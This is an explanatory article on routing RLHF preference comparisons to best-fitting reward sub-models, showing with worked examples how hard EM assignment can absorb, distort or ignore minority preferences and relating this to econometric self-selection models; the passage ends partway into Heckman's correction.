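# Does Routing Preference Data to the Best-Fitting Model Discard Hard-to-Fit Values?

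## What does it mean to route preference data to the best-fitting model?

Developers shape chatbots and other language models partly with preference data, a collection of comparisons. In each comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives every response a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. Usually one reward model serves everybody. Some researchers instead train several reward models, or several chatbots, side by side, and give each person's comparisons to whichever of these sub-models already predicts them best. This method, called best-fit routing, is meant to keep different preferences apart, but it is less clear what happens to a preference that none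 of the sub-models predicts well.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the chance that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between the two scores $r$:

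$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Suppose the model scores one response 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks the first is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the person picked the first response, this loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the person picked the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the gap in the other direction almost three times as strongly. Because surprising choices have the strongest effect on the scores, it matters a good deal which sub-model receives them.

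Now suppose that out of 100 people, 80 always prefer a short answer and 20 always prefer a long one. A single score minimizes the average loss by setting the gap at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which gives the short answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The average loss is then 0.50. A larger reward model does not help, because *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the population is a mixture of groups with different preferences, any single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no choice of reward function removes. A chatbot trained to maximize the single score will learn to favor short answers for all 100 people.

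The reward model never sees who made each judgment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context and illustrate it with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Trained on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money. *Distributional Preference Learning* also proves that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a single reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which measures how often a response would beat a randomly drawn alternative. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this rule favors broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others dislike, and the usual reading of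 the model treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth.

The size of the gap often doesn't show that opinion is split, although in principle it could. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that, on human judgments, reward models score the two responses about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree.

### Several sub-models and the loop that trains them

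A mixture model replaces the single score with $K$ sub-models, each with its own reward function $r_k$ and a weight $w_k$ for its share of the data:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')\big)$$

With two sub-models, the first can score the short answer 3 points above the long one, and the second can score it 3 points below. If every person's comparisons reach the right sub-model, each sub-model predicts its own group's choices with probability 0.95, and the average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.05. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, compare this change to moving from an election with one winner to an election with several. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) notes that economists and marketing researchers have long fitted such mixtures as latent-class choice models, a practice older than language models.

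Nobody tells the method which person belongs where, so it has to work out the memberships and the reward functions together. The usual tool is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between the two. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, write out the steps in full for a related case, where simulated users label stretches of robot movement good or bad. Applied to comparisons, the loop runs as follows:

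1. Start the $K$ sub-models with different parameters, for instance at random.
2. For each person $i$ and each sub-model $k$, multiply together the probabilities that the sub-model gives to the person's recorded choices. The product is the likelihood $L_{ik}$.
3. Assign the person to the sub-models on the strength of these likelihoods.
4. Refit each sub-model on the data it has received.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the assignments or the fit no longer change.

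This example applies steps 2 and 3 to an invented person with five comparisons. Each entry is the probability that a sub-model assigns to the response the person chose.

| Comparison | Sub-model 1 | Sub-model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Product $L_{ik}$ | 0.094 | 0.042 |

Soft assignment shares the person out in proportion to the probability of belonging to each cluster, where a cluster is the set of people that the method has put together and $\rho_k$ is the cluster's prior weight:

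$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{l}\rho_{l}L_{il}}$$

With equal priors, sub-model 1 gets 69% of the person and sub-model 2 gets 31%; in the refitting step, each comparison counts with those weights. Hard assignment sends everything to the winner:

$$\hat z_i=\arg\max_k \gamma_{ik}$$

Sub-model 1 now trains on all five of this person's comparisons at full weight, including the fourth, which sub-model 2 predicted better, while sub-model 2 trains on none of them.

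The difference shrinks as people supply more data. If the same pattern of choices continued for 50 comparisons instead of five, the likelihood ratio would grow from about 2.2 to over 3,000, and soft assignment would also give sub-model 1 almost all the weight. So soft assignment mainly protects people who have made few comparisons or whose choices fit two sub-models about equally well.

Kim and colleagues compromise between hard and soft updates. They assign each user to one cluster but also count the user's labels in every other cluster with a small weight $\nu$. They avoid purely hard updates because a sub-model whose cluster has few users trains on a very small and possibly biased set of labels, overfits, and destabilizes the next round of assignments. Fully soft updates, on the other hand, blur the clusters together.

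Methods that train a separate model for each cluster of users do not always serve each cluster with its own model. The version of the loop in *The Sign Estimator* (2025) assigns users to clusters, then averages the fitted sub-models, weighted by cluster size, to estimate the population's mean preference. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the clusters to train one policy that does as well as possible for the worst-served cluster.

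### Clustering people: Park and colleagues

The plainest example of best-fit routing for language models comes from Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They divide $N$ people into $K$ clusters and choose the reward functions that solve

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{k}\ \sum_{j}\log P_{r_k}(\text{choice } j \text{ of person } i)$$

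The inner maximum is the routing rule, so each person affects the objective only through the sub-model that fits them best. The output is one policy (a trained chatbot) per cluster and a map from people to clusters. The practical algorithm combines EM with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the paper's theory, choosing $K$ involves a trade-off, since more clusters can match individuals more closely but leave each sub-model with less data.

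They tested the method on a public dataset of human preferences, in which paid annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The test sorted only five annotators, with 5,373 comparisons each, into two clusters. The smaller cluster could hold at most two people, so the experiment can show that clustering is workable, but it provides little evidence about a minority of 2% or 5%.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) followed this up with 21 annotators from the same dataset. It grouped them into two clusters using learned numerical profiles instead of routing by likelihood directly. A single reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, while the two cluster models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three accuracies are close to the 50% expected from chance, and a gain of about one point is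 weak evidence that the clusters reflect real groups. The paper reports accuracy for each cluster but not for each annotator, so readers can't tell whether there were people whom neither model served.

### Comparisons, people and prompts as the unit of routing

Park and colleagues assign each person, rather than each comparison, to a model. This uses all of a person's recorded choices, which is why the evidence can add up as it does in the table, but it requires a label saying who made each comparison, and many datasets lack one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that with two or more types of user, anonymous comparisons do not determine even which response has the higher average reward. The same paper considers a much richer dataset, in which every type of user judges every pair. A method that trains a single policy directly can then find the right answer, but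 the loss function that achieves this uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

Other methods route single comparisons and need no names. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, compute for each comparison the share that belongs to sub-model $k$,

$$q_k=\frac{w_k(x)\,\sigma_k}{\sum_{l} w_l(x)\,\sigma_l}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the probability that sub-model $k$ gives to the recorded choice. One choice is weak evidence about anything. It also means that the method can split a person up: under hard assignment by comparison, the fourth row of the table would go to sub-model 2 and most of the others to sub-model 1, although the same individual made all five choices for what may have been a single coherent reason.

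In a third design, Shen and colleagues train a network that takes the prompt and outputs the weight of each sub-model, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on only one. This works well if disagreement depends on the topic, for example if coding questions call for one standard and poems for another. It cannot separate two people who disagree about the same prompt, because both get identical weights. Fit also still affects training, because when the mixture formula is optimized, each comparison mostly updates the sub-models that gave the recorded choice a high probability, in the proportions $q_k$ above.

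### Choosing a sub-model when there is no choice to look at

Routing by fit requires a recorded choice, which the training data contains. Once the chatbot is in use, a new prompt arrives with no recorded choice, so neither $L_{ik}$ nor $q_k$ can be computed for it. The developer therefore needs a second rule to decide which sub-model answers.

For people who took part in training, the map that Park and colleagues produce is such a rule, but it can't place a newcomer until they have made some comparisons of their own. Bohne and colleagues instead train a gating network, which takes the prompt and, if available, data about the user, to approximate the shares $q_k$. The network learns the average share among cases with similar inputs. If 80% of the weight on a certain kind of prompt went to sub-model 1, and nothing in the input distinguishes the people behind the other 20%, then everyone who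 sends such a prompt gets 80% sub-model 1 and 20% sub-model 2. A minority can therefore have a sub-model that represents it accurately and still be served mostly by another. Nowak's model avoids this mismatch between training and use in one respect, since its gate depends on the participant's context in both, but he has so far fitted it only to a simulated population.

### Absorbed, distorted, ignored

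A group's preferences can be lost in several ways. A group here means people who share a pattern of preference, whether or not any method finds it.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people want brief answers, 35 want detailed ones, and five care most that the chatbot admits when it is unsure. The developer trains two sub-models. The five lean slightly toward brevity, so the "brief" sub-model fits them better and receives their data, but it learns mostly from the 60 people who want brief answers. The five are absorbed, meaning that the method has assigned their data to a sub-model that another group dominates.

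A group's preferences can also be distorted when it has its own sub-model. For example, a group may like short answers to factual questions and long answers to medical ones. If the method routes each comparison separately, the sub-model for brevity tends to get the comparisons where the short answer won, while the group's medical judgments go to other sub-models. The sub-model for brevity then learns that shorter is always better, which the group does not believe. This is a form of selection bias, an error that arises when the outcome of an observation affects whether it is used.

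Finally, a method may ignore a group by dropping its data or giving them so little weight that no sub-model reflects them. *RE-PO* (2025) shows how this could happen in a system with one shared model. It uses EM to estimate each annotator's reliability, the probability that their label matches the shared preference, from how well their choices agree with the model. If the model is held fixed and gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.2, an initial reliability of 0.9 drops to 0.69 after one update, 0.36 after two and 0.12 after three. At 0.5, the annotator's labels have no influence. Below 0.5, they count as evidence for the response the annotator rejected, unless the developer sets a floor. This is the desired result when the annotator is careless, but the same calculation applies to a careful annotator with unusual values.

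None of this has to show up in the training figures. Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed cluster priors, their loop never lowers its overall objective from one round to the next, but that objective is a sum over everyone. In the example of 100 people, a single model might have an average loss of 0.55 on the first group, 0.85 on the second and 0.70 on the five. With two sub-models, the losses might become 0.30, 0.35 and 1.20. The overall average would fall from 0.66 to 0.36, which looks like a success, but the average loss for the five would rise from 0.70 to 1.20, well above the 0.69 that random guessing would give.

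Hard routing of single comparisons can make a good fit even less meaningful. Suppose one sub-model assigns large, arbitrary scores and the other assigns exactly the opposite scores. Whatever a person chose, one of the two predicted it with confidence, so best-fit routing finds a nearly perfect match for every comparison in the dataset, even though neither sub-model has learned anything about anyone's preferences. The mixture formula with equal weights avoids this problem because it averages the two predictions, giving every choice a probability of exactly 0.5.

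## Why does assigning data by fit bias what each model learns?

Best-fit routing can produce a misleading fit even when the sub-models start out sensible or exactly right, because hard assignment uses the same choices to decide which sub-model receives them and then to train that sub-model. Each sub-model therefore trains on choices it already fit better than the other sub-models did.

### What a sub-model learns after hard assignment

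Let $y$ be the record that the method routes as one unit, either a single comparison or all the comparisons of one person. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the population and its members produce the record $y$ with probability $f_g(y)$, then records in the whole population follow the distribution

$$Q(y)=\sum_g \pi_g f_g(y)$$

The developer would like each sub-model to learn one of the $f_g$. Hard assignment instead divides the possible records into regions, where region $R_k$ contains every record that sub-model $k$ fits better than its rivals do. In the next step, sub-model $k$ trains only on records from $R_k$. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, write the distribution of these records as

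$$Q_k(y)=\frac{Q(y)}{w_k}\ \text{ for } y\in R_k, \qquad w_k=\Pr(y\in R_k)$$

So training pulls each sub-model toward $Q_k$, a slice of the whole population's records, and not toward any $f_g$.

If every comparison is between the same two responses, A and B, a sub-model has only one number to learn, the probability of choosing A. Its best fit is the share of A choices among the data it received:

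$$\hat p_k=\sum_g \Pr(g\mid R_k)\;\mathbb{E}[\text{share of A choices}\mid g,\,R_k]$$

What a model learns from its cluster can differ from a group's true average in two ways. First, the cluster may contain people from other groups. Second, even people in the right cluster were assigned there because their choices happened to look typical of it, and those choices are more extreme than the ones they would make on average. Wage data has the same structure because workers select the jobs that suit them, and economists describe it with the Roy and Heckman models.

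The two examples below are invented to show how large the errors can get. Their numbers are calculated averages over many possible samples, not results from a study of human preferences.

### Example 1: routing single comparisons

Suppose everyone has the same mild preference and picks A over B with probability 0.7. The developer doesn't know this and trains two sub-models. One happens to start by giving A a probability of 0.75, and the other 0.65. The method routes each comparison separately.

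When a person picks A, sub-model 1 gave that choice a probability of 0.75 and sub-model 2 gave it 0.65, so sub-model 1 receives the comparison. When a person picks B, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.35, and sub-model 2 receives it. All the A choices go to sub-model 1 and all the B choices go to sub-model 2. After refitting, sub-model 1 predicts A with probability 1 and sub-model 2 predicts A with probability 0. Another round sends every comparison to the same place as before, so the loop stops there. (Under the Bradley–Terry formula, no finite score gap gives a probability of exactly 1. In practice, training would keep pushing the scores apart until a limit on the number of steps or on the size of the scores stopped it.)

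The output looks as if 70% of people always want A and 30% always want B, although no such people exist. A chatbot trained on sub-model 2 would always give response B, which every person in the population rejects 70% of the time. This error cannot be detected from the overall choice rate, because averaging the two sub-models, weighted by their shares of the data, predicts A with probability $0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0=0.7$, exactly as observed.

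The training loss is no warning either. A model that correctly predicts 0.7 for everybody has an average loss of 0.61, while the average loss after routing falls to zero. Kearns and colleagues derived a formula that explains the difference. For hard assignment to the best-fitting of the sub-models $P_k$,

$$\text{average loss}=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_k\,\|\,P_k)+H(Q)-H(w)$$

Here KL measures how poorly a sub-model matches the data it received, $H(Q)$ is the uncertainty in the records, and $H(w)$ is the uncertainty about which cluster a record will land in. In Example 1, the KL terms are zero and both uncertainties equal 0.61, so they cancel. The assignment already reveals the choice, and the loss does not penalize using that information.

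In this example, soft assignment neither exaggerates nor corrects the difference. With equal weights, sub-model 1 receives 54% of each A choice and 42% of each B choice. Refitting returns sub-model 1 to exactly 0.75 and sub-model 2 to 0.65. Had they started at 0.9 and 0.5, they would have stayed there. Any starting pair whose weighted average is 0.7 fits isolated choices on this question equally well, so the starting values determine which two "groups" the developer finds.

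*Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models* (Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel, 2024) shows the same effect in image data. The researchers generated two million images of pure noise and ran one round of clustering on them, with portraits of 12 mathematicians as the starting guesses. Hard and soft assignment both produced 12 images that resembled the portraits. The researchers also proved that each estimate correlates positively with its starting guess, however much noise one averages, and that the effect tends to be stronger when the starting guesses are less alike. Their result covers a single round on simulated images, so it does not show that the bias would persist through longer training of a reward model. But if a developer chose the starting points with certain themes in mind, clusters that match those themes are weak evidence of real groups.

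### Example 2: routing people

Routing each person, instead of each comparison, to a sub-model bases each routing decision on more evidence. In this example, 100 people form two real groups, 90 who choose A with probability 0.7 and 10 who choose A with probability 0.3. Each person makes five comparisons. To favor the method, the two sub-models start at the true values, 0.7 and 0.3.

The table gives the expected number of people from each group for every possible number of A choices. The last column is the share of a person's data that soft assignment would give to the minority sub-model, using the true group sizes as weights.

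| A choices out of 5 | Majority people | Minority people | Hard, likelihood alone | Hard, weighted by group size | Soft share to minority sub-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | minority | minority | 88% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | minority | minority | 59% |
| 2 | 11.9 | 3.1 | minority | majority | 21% |
| 3 | 27.8 | 1.3 | majority | majority | 5% |
| 4 | 32.4 | 0.3 | majority | majority | 1% |
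| 5 | 15.1 | 0.0 | majority | majority | 0.2% |

**Likelihood alone.** If a person chose A $k$ times, the likelihood under the majority sub-model divided by the likelihood under the minority sub-model is $(7/3)^{2k-5}$. The ratio is below 1 for two A choices or fewer, so everyone with such a record goes to the minority cluster. The expected numbers from the two groups are

$$90\,\big[0.3^5+5(0.7)(0.3)^4+10(0.7)^2(0.3)^3\big]=90\times 0.163\approx 14.7$$

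$$10\,\big[0.7^5+5(0.3)(0.7)^4+10(0.3)^2(0.7)^3\big]=10\times 0.837\approx 8.4$$

The minority cluster has about 23 members, more than twice as many as the real minority, and 64% of them belong to the majority. This happens because even a small error rate in a large group can misassign more people than the small group contains.

These 23 people made about 115 comparisons and chose A in 36 of them, so the minority sub-model refits to 0.31. The majority sub-model refits to 0.76. With these new values, both sub-models give a person's choices equal likelihood at about 2.7 A choices. This is still between two and three, so another round assigns everyone as before.

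The value of 0.31 is close to the true 0.3 only because two errors offset each other. In these five comparisons, the cluster's majority members chose A 36% of the time and its minority members 23%. If the same 23 people made new comparisons, they would choose A about 55% of the time, their usual rate. Their sub-model would still predict 31%, because it was fitted to the choices that put them in the cluster.

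**Weighted by group size.** Suppose that the method also knows that the groups make up 90% and 10% of the population and multiplies the likelihoods by these shares. For a person with two A choices, the ratio becomes $9\times(3/7)=3.9$, so this person now goes to the majority cluster. For a person with one A choice it is $9\times(3/7)^3=0.71$, and the person stays in the minority cluster. The expected numbers in the minority cluster are

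$$90\,\big[0.3^5+5(0.7)(0.3)^4\big]\approx 2.8, \qquad 10\,\big[0.7^5+5(0.3)(0.7)^4\big]\approx 5.3$$

The minority cluster therefore has about eight people. The other 4.7 members of the minority, or 47% of it, are now in the majority cluster. Everyone in the minority cluster is there because they chose A at most once. Together they made about 40 comparisons and chose A in six, so their sub-model refits to a 0.15 probability of choosing A. In Bradley–Terry terms, its score gap in favor of B is about twice the minority's real gap. A chatbot that maximizes this sub-model's score would learn an aversion to A that the minority doesn't have.

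The majority sub-model stays at 0.70. With the weights also updated, the new dividing line is at about 1.1 A choices, so another round leaves this outcome unchanged too.

Weighting by group size puts about 7.5 people in the wrong cluster overall, compared with 16.3 when the method uses likelihood alone. But weighting misplaces 47% of the minority and only 3% of the majority, whereas likelihood alone misplaces 16% of each. A developer who measured only overall clustering accuracy would choose the weighted version and would not notice that it assigns almost half of the minority to the wrong sub-model.

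Both outcomes match what Kearns and colleagues predicted from their formula. Because $H(w)$ is largest when the clusters are equal in size, unweighted hard assignment is biased toward splitting the data evenly, whatever the true group sizes are. Weighting the clusters by size essentially removes this bias. Kearns and colleagues also argued that hard assignment will usually find models that overlap less than those EM finds. In Example 2, the true values are 0.40 apart, while the refitted values are 0.45 apart without weights and 0.55 apart with weights.

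With 25 comparisons per person, assigning people by likelihood alone puts under 2% of each group in the wrong cluster. But of the about 11 people in the minority cluster, 1.6, or one in seven, still belong to the majority, and the cluster's sub-model refits to 0.32.

The more alike the groups are, the more comparisons the method needs from each person. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it would still misplace 15% of people after 25 comparisons each, about the same share as after five in the original example. The annotators in the experiment by Park and colleagues each supplied thousands of comparisons, so the experiment does not show how the method would treat people who have made only a few.

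### Why soft assignment can avoid the bias

The last column of the table shows the effect of EM's soft assignment. About 15 people chose A exactly twice, and about three of them belong to the minority, but the method can't identify which three. Hard assignment must send all 15 to one sub-model, so it misassigns either 12 people or three. Soft assignment counts each of the 15 as 21% minority, which adds up to the correct total of 3.1 people. Because all 15 have the same record, it doesn't matter whose data supply that weight.

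The same thing happens for every record. If the sub-models and weights are correct, the soft share of group $k$ is $\gamma_k(y)=\pi_k f_k(y)/Q(y)$, and the data that reach its sub-model have the distribution

$$\gamma_k(y)\,Q(y)=\pi_k f_k(y)$$

This is the group's own distribution multiplied by its size. In Example 2, refitting returns 0.7 and 0.3, so the true values are a fixed point, meaning that EM stays at them once it reaches them. Hard assignment replaces $\gamma_k$ with 0 or 1, and the equation no longer holds.

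Soft assignment also needs the right weights. If a developer used it in Example 2 but fixed both weights at one half, a single round would move the minority sub-model from 0.30 to 0.43, because it would receive a small share of the data from each of many majority members. Standard EM re-estimates the weights in each round. Developers can also correct the bias in Example 2 in other ways, which require more data or computation.

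### Unlimited people do not remove the bias

Collecting more data does not necessarily reduce this bias, although it reduces most statistical errors. In Example 2, the results depend on the proportions of the two groups and the number of comparisons per person. With nine million people in the majority and one million in the minority, the sub-models would still refit to 0.76 and 0.31, or to 0.70 and 0.15.

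Bryant and Williamson (1978), in *Asymptotic-Behavior of Classification Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, showed that, in general, estimates based on hard assignment remain biased as the number of observations grows without limit. This extended earlier work by Marriott on normally distributed data. From numerical examples with normal distributions and a genetics problem, they concluded that the bias can be severe, but they found it hard to state a simple rule for when it will be.

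*The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures* (Serov, Balanov and Bendory, 2026) comes closer to such a rule. It studies equally common groups whose members scatter around a center with variance $\sigma^2$. A method can assume a different variance $\tau^2$, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, soft assignment turns into hard assignment. Hard assignment therefore amounts to treating every observation as free of noise.

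When $\tau=\sigma$, the best-fitting centers are the true ones at any noise level. When $\tau$ is smaller than $\sigma$ by any fixed factor and the groups overlap heavily, the method converges on the wrong centers even with infinite data, and the squared error grows at least in proportion to $\sigma^2$. Hard assignment has the same problem. If the groups are far apart relative to the noise, the bias is exponentially small, on the order of $\exp(-\Delta^2/8\sigma^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two closest centers.

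Serov and colleagues showed how much this can matter by simulating ten million images, each a very noisy copy of one of two portraits. EM recovered both portraits, while *k*-means, the standard hard-assignment method, returned something that looked like noise. In a second simulation, they started both methods at the true centers. EM kept improving with more data, but beyond a certain noise level *k*-means stopped improving however many images it received, so a poor starting point does not explain its failure.

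For preference data, this implies that sharpening soft assignments, for example by raising the likelihoods to a power before computing the shares, brings back some of the bias of hard assignment. Too much softening is also harmful. For two symmetric groups, Serov and colleagues prove that once $\tau^2/\sigma^2$ exceeds 1 plus the signal-to-noise ratio, a solution in which both centers merge at the overall average becomes stable. The equivalent in a preference model would be two sub-models that both learn the population average. These theorems concern Gaussian data, though, and nobody has derived the thresholds for reward models.

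### When hard assignment beats EM

*Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures* (Langevin, 2026), an econometrics paper, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that maximizing the mixture likelihood, as EM does, can produce large errors in finite samples, and that a method based on hard classification can do better.

In Langevin's analysis, EM goes wrong because of outliers. When two groups overlap heavily, the mixture sometimes achieves its highest likelihood by using one component for a few extreme observations and the other for everyone else, which merges the two real groups. Langevin simulated two groups of equal size with means of 0.25 and −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. The bias in the estimated means and standard deviations tended to increase with the sample size, up to the largest sample of 10,000. With means of 0.75 and −0.75, the errors fell sharply somewhere between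 1,000 and 10,000 observations. EM's estimates do approach the true values given enough data, but a developer may not have that much.

Langevin's alternative also uses hard assignment, and he cites Bryant and Williamson's result. His improvement depends on the classifier being consistent, a condition that their result does not include. A classifier is consistent if the proportion of observations it misclassifies goes to zero. To achieve this, he supplies more information about each observation, either additional outcomes or other variables whose distribution differs between the groups. The loop also has to start close enough to the true values.

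In one set of simulations, Langevin followed 500 individuals from two groups over five periods. With five extra variables, the classification method placed nearly everyone correctly in at least 95% of the runs, and its estimates were much more precise than EM's. Adding a third group without adding variables made the classification less accurate. When the misclassification rate rose well above zero, neither method consistently beat the other. Langevin also applied both methods to the healthcare spending of 1,330 older patients in Quebec. There, classification reduced the prediction error on new data by 17.6% compared with the best EM result.

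So the two papers are consistent. Bryant and Williamson increase the number of observations while each one stays as ambiguous as before, and the bias persists. Langevin increases the information about each observation until almost no ambiguity is left, which removes the source of the bias. Example 2 contains both cases. Adding people who each make five comparisons leaves the minority sub-model unchanged, while increasing the comparisons per person from five to 25 removes most of the misassignment.

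EM's weakness is less certain to carry over to preference data. Langevin's argument requires outcomes with an unbounded or very large range, so that a few observations can lie far from the rest. Five choices between A and B have only six possible totals, and no annotator can be more extreme than five out of five. EM can still do badly with few annotators, but outliers are less likely to be the reason. Langevin's finding that extra information helps transfers most directly. If the developer knows something about people that predicts their group, such as their language or profession, hard assignment becomes safer, but it remains risky for someone with five comparisons and no other data.

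### Can EM find the right answer?

Even if the truth is a fixed point of EM, the loop may not reach it. The closest problem with a well-developed theory is mixed linear regression, in which each observation follows one of several linear equations, with no record of which. A set of reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of features has much the same structure. The main difference is that regression outcomes are numbers with Gaussian noise, while a comparison records only which response was chosen, so the theorems apply to reward models by analogy.

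Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, analyzed EM on a mixture of two equally common regressions with exactly opposite coefficients. With unlimited data, each round at least halves the estimate's distance from the true coefficients, provided the signal is strong enough compared with the noise and the starting error is at most 1/32 of the length of the true coefficient vector.

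That requirement is demanding for a method that often starts at random, and Klusowski, Yang and Brinda (2018) relaxed it in *Estimating the Coefficients of a Mixture of Two Linear Regressions*. In their version, the starting vector has to point within about 32 degrees of the true vector, but it can be much too long. Their guarantee assumes a signal at least 40 times as large as the noise, a condition few preference datasets could meet. They also proved that from some starting points on the correct side, a round of EM moves the estimate away from the true vector.

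Later researchers proved that EM for two regressions converges from almost any starting point, but Langevin notes that those results assume equal group sizes and known variances. *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (2026) reports that, for more than two regressions, researchers have proved convergence only when EM starts near the solution and the noise is limited. It also cites proofs that EM can fail to reach the best solution for mixtures of more than two Gaussians.

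Developers also have to guess how many groups there are. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (2025) studies EM when the model has more components than the data. The spurious coefficients shrink to less than a third of the noise level within three rounds. If the components start with equal weights, however, the coefficients then shrink extremely slowly, so a developer who stops early may be left with two slightly different sub-models for a single group. The problem is easier without noise. *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm* (2025) proves that EM then correctly gives all the weight to one regression if only one generated the data. In Example 1, by contrast, EM never detects that there is only one group, because a single choice between A and B carries too little information.

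In *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions*, Kwon and Caramanis (2019) prove the result that bears most directly on minorities. For any number of groups $k$, of unequal size and with some noise, EM converges to the true coefficients if the groups are far enough apart and the initial estimates are good enough. They also point out that alternating minimization, a hard-assignment method with guarantees for noiseless data, is inconsistent when there is noise.

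Kwon and Caramanis's conditions become stricter as the groups become more unequal. Let $\rho$ be the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest. The guarantee requires the closest pair of groups to be separated by at least a constant times $k\rho\log^2(k\rho)$, in units of the noise. For a given separation, the permitted starting error shrinks in proportion to $1/\rho$. In Example 2, $\rho$ is 9, so EM would have to start nine times closer to the truth than with two equal groups. The data needed in each round is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so a 10% minority requires five times as much as an even split. These conditions are sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary, since Kwon and Caramanis leave open how much separation EM needs.

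## What does the econometrics of self-selection add?

Labor economists face a similar problem when they estimate wages, because people tend to take the jobs that pay them best. Since 1951 they have worked out how large the resulting bias is, how to correct it and when the correction fails. Their work consists of theorems and of studies of wages, migration and housing. None of it measured human preferences between chatbot responses, so it applies to best-fit routing only where the structure is the same.

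### Roy's hunters and fishers

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described a village where people can either hunt rabbits or fish. Each villager has some skill at both and picks the one that pays them more, so the people in each occupation are not a random sample of the village (Hotz, 2011, *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*). The gap between the average earnings of hunters and fishers therefore need not show how much a hunter could gain by switching to fishing. It would show this if the distribution of incomes were arbitrary, but Roy rejected that view, which economists at the time held and attributed to "historical accident" (quoted in Williams, 2015, *Self-selection*).

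A statistician never observes what a hunter would have earned from fishing. *What Makes A Good Fisherman?* (Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a village where fishing pays more than hunting on average, but income from fishing also varies more from person to person. Almost all the people who would be bad at fishing hunt instead, so the average income of those who fish overstates what a typical villager would earn by fishing.

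The size of the bias depends on how the two skills vary and how closely they are related. Suppose that log wages are normally distributed, with the same mean in both occupations, standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_h$, and correlation $\rho$. Hotz's formulas, which follow a 1987 paper on migration by George Borjas, then give the average advantage of the people in each occupation over a random villager doing the same work:

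$$\text{fishers: } \frac{\sigma_f^2-\rho\sigma_f\sigma_h}{\sigma_\nu}\times 0.798, \qquad \text{hunters: } \frac{\sigma_h^2-\rho\sigma_f\sigma_h}{\sigma_\nu}\times 0.798$$

Here $\sigma_\nu$ is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two log wages. If the two skills are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, each occupation's average is 0.56 too high.

With other values, the two biases can have opposite signs. Let $\sigma_f=0.6$, $\sigma_h=0.2$ and $\rho=0.8$, so that good hunters tend to be good fishers too, but fishing rewards skill more. The fishers' average log wage is then 0.46 above what random villagers would earn from fishing, a difference of almost 60%. The hunters' average is 0.10 below what random villagers would earn from hunting, because most of the best hunters have left to fish. In *Overview*, a set of lecture slides on Roy's model, Heckman (2023)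 states that this negative selection requires the covariance of the two skills to lie between their variances. Selection cannot be negative in both occupations, because the numerators of the two formulas add up to $\sigma_\nu^2$, which is positive.

### Heckman's correction

In 1979 James Heckman published the correction for selection bias that most economists now learn first. It applies when a researcher observes an outcome for only some people, such as wages for people who have jobs. Let the wage be $y=x\beta+u$, where $x$ contains characteristics such as education. A person works if $z\gamma+v>0$, where $z$ contains the observed factors that affect the decision to work. The unobserved terms $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and 1, respectively.

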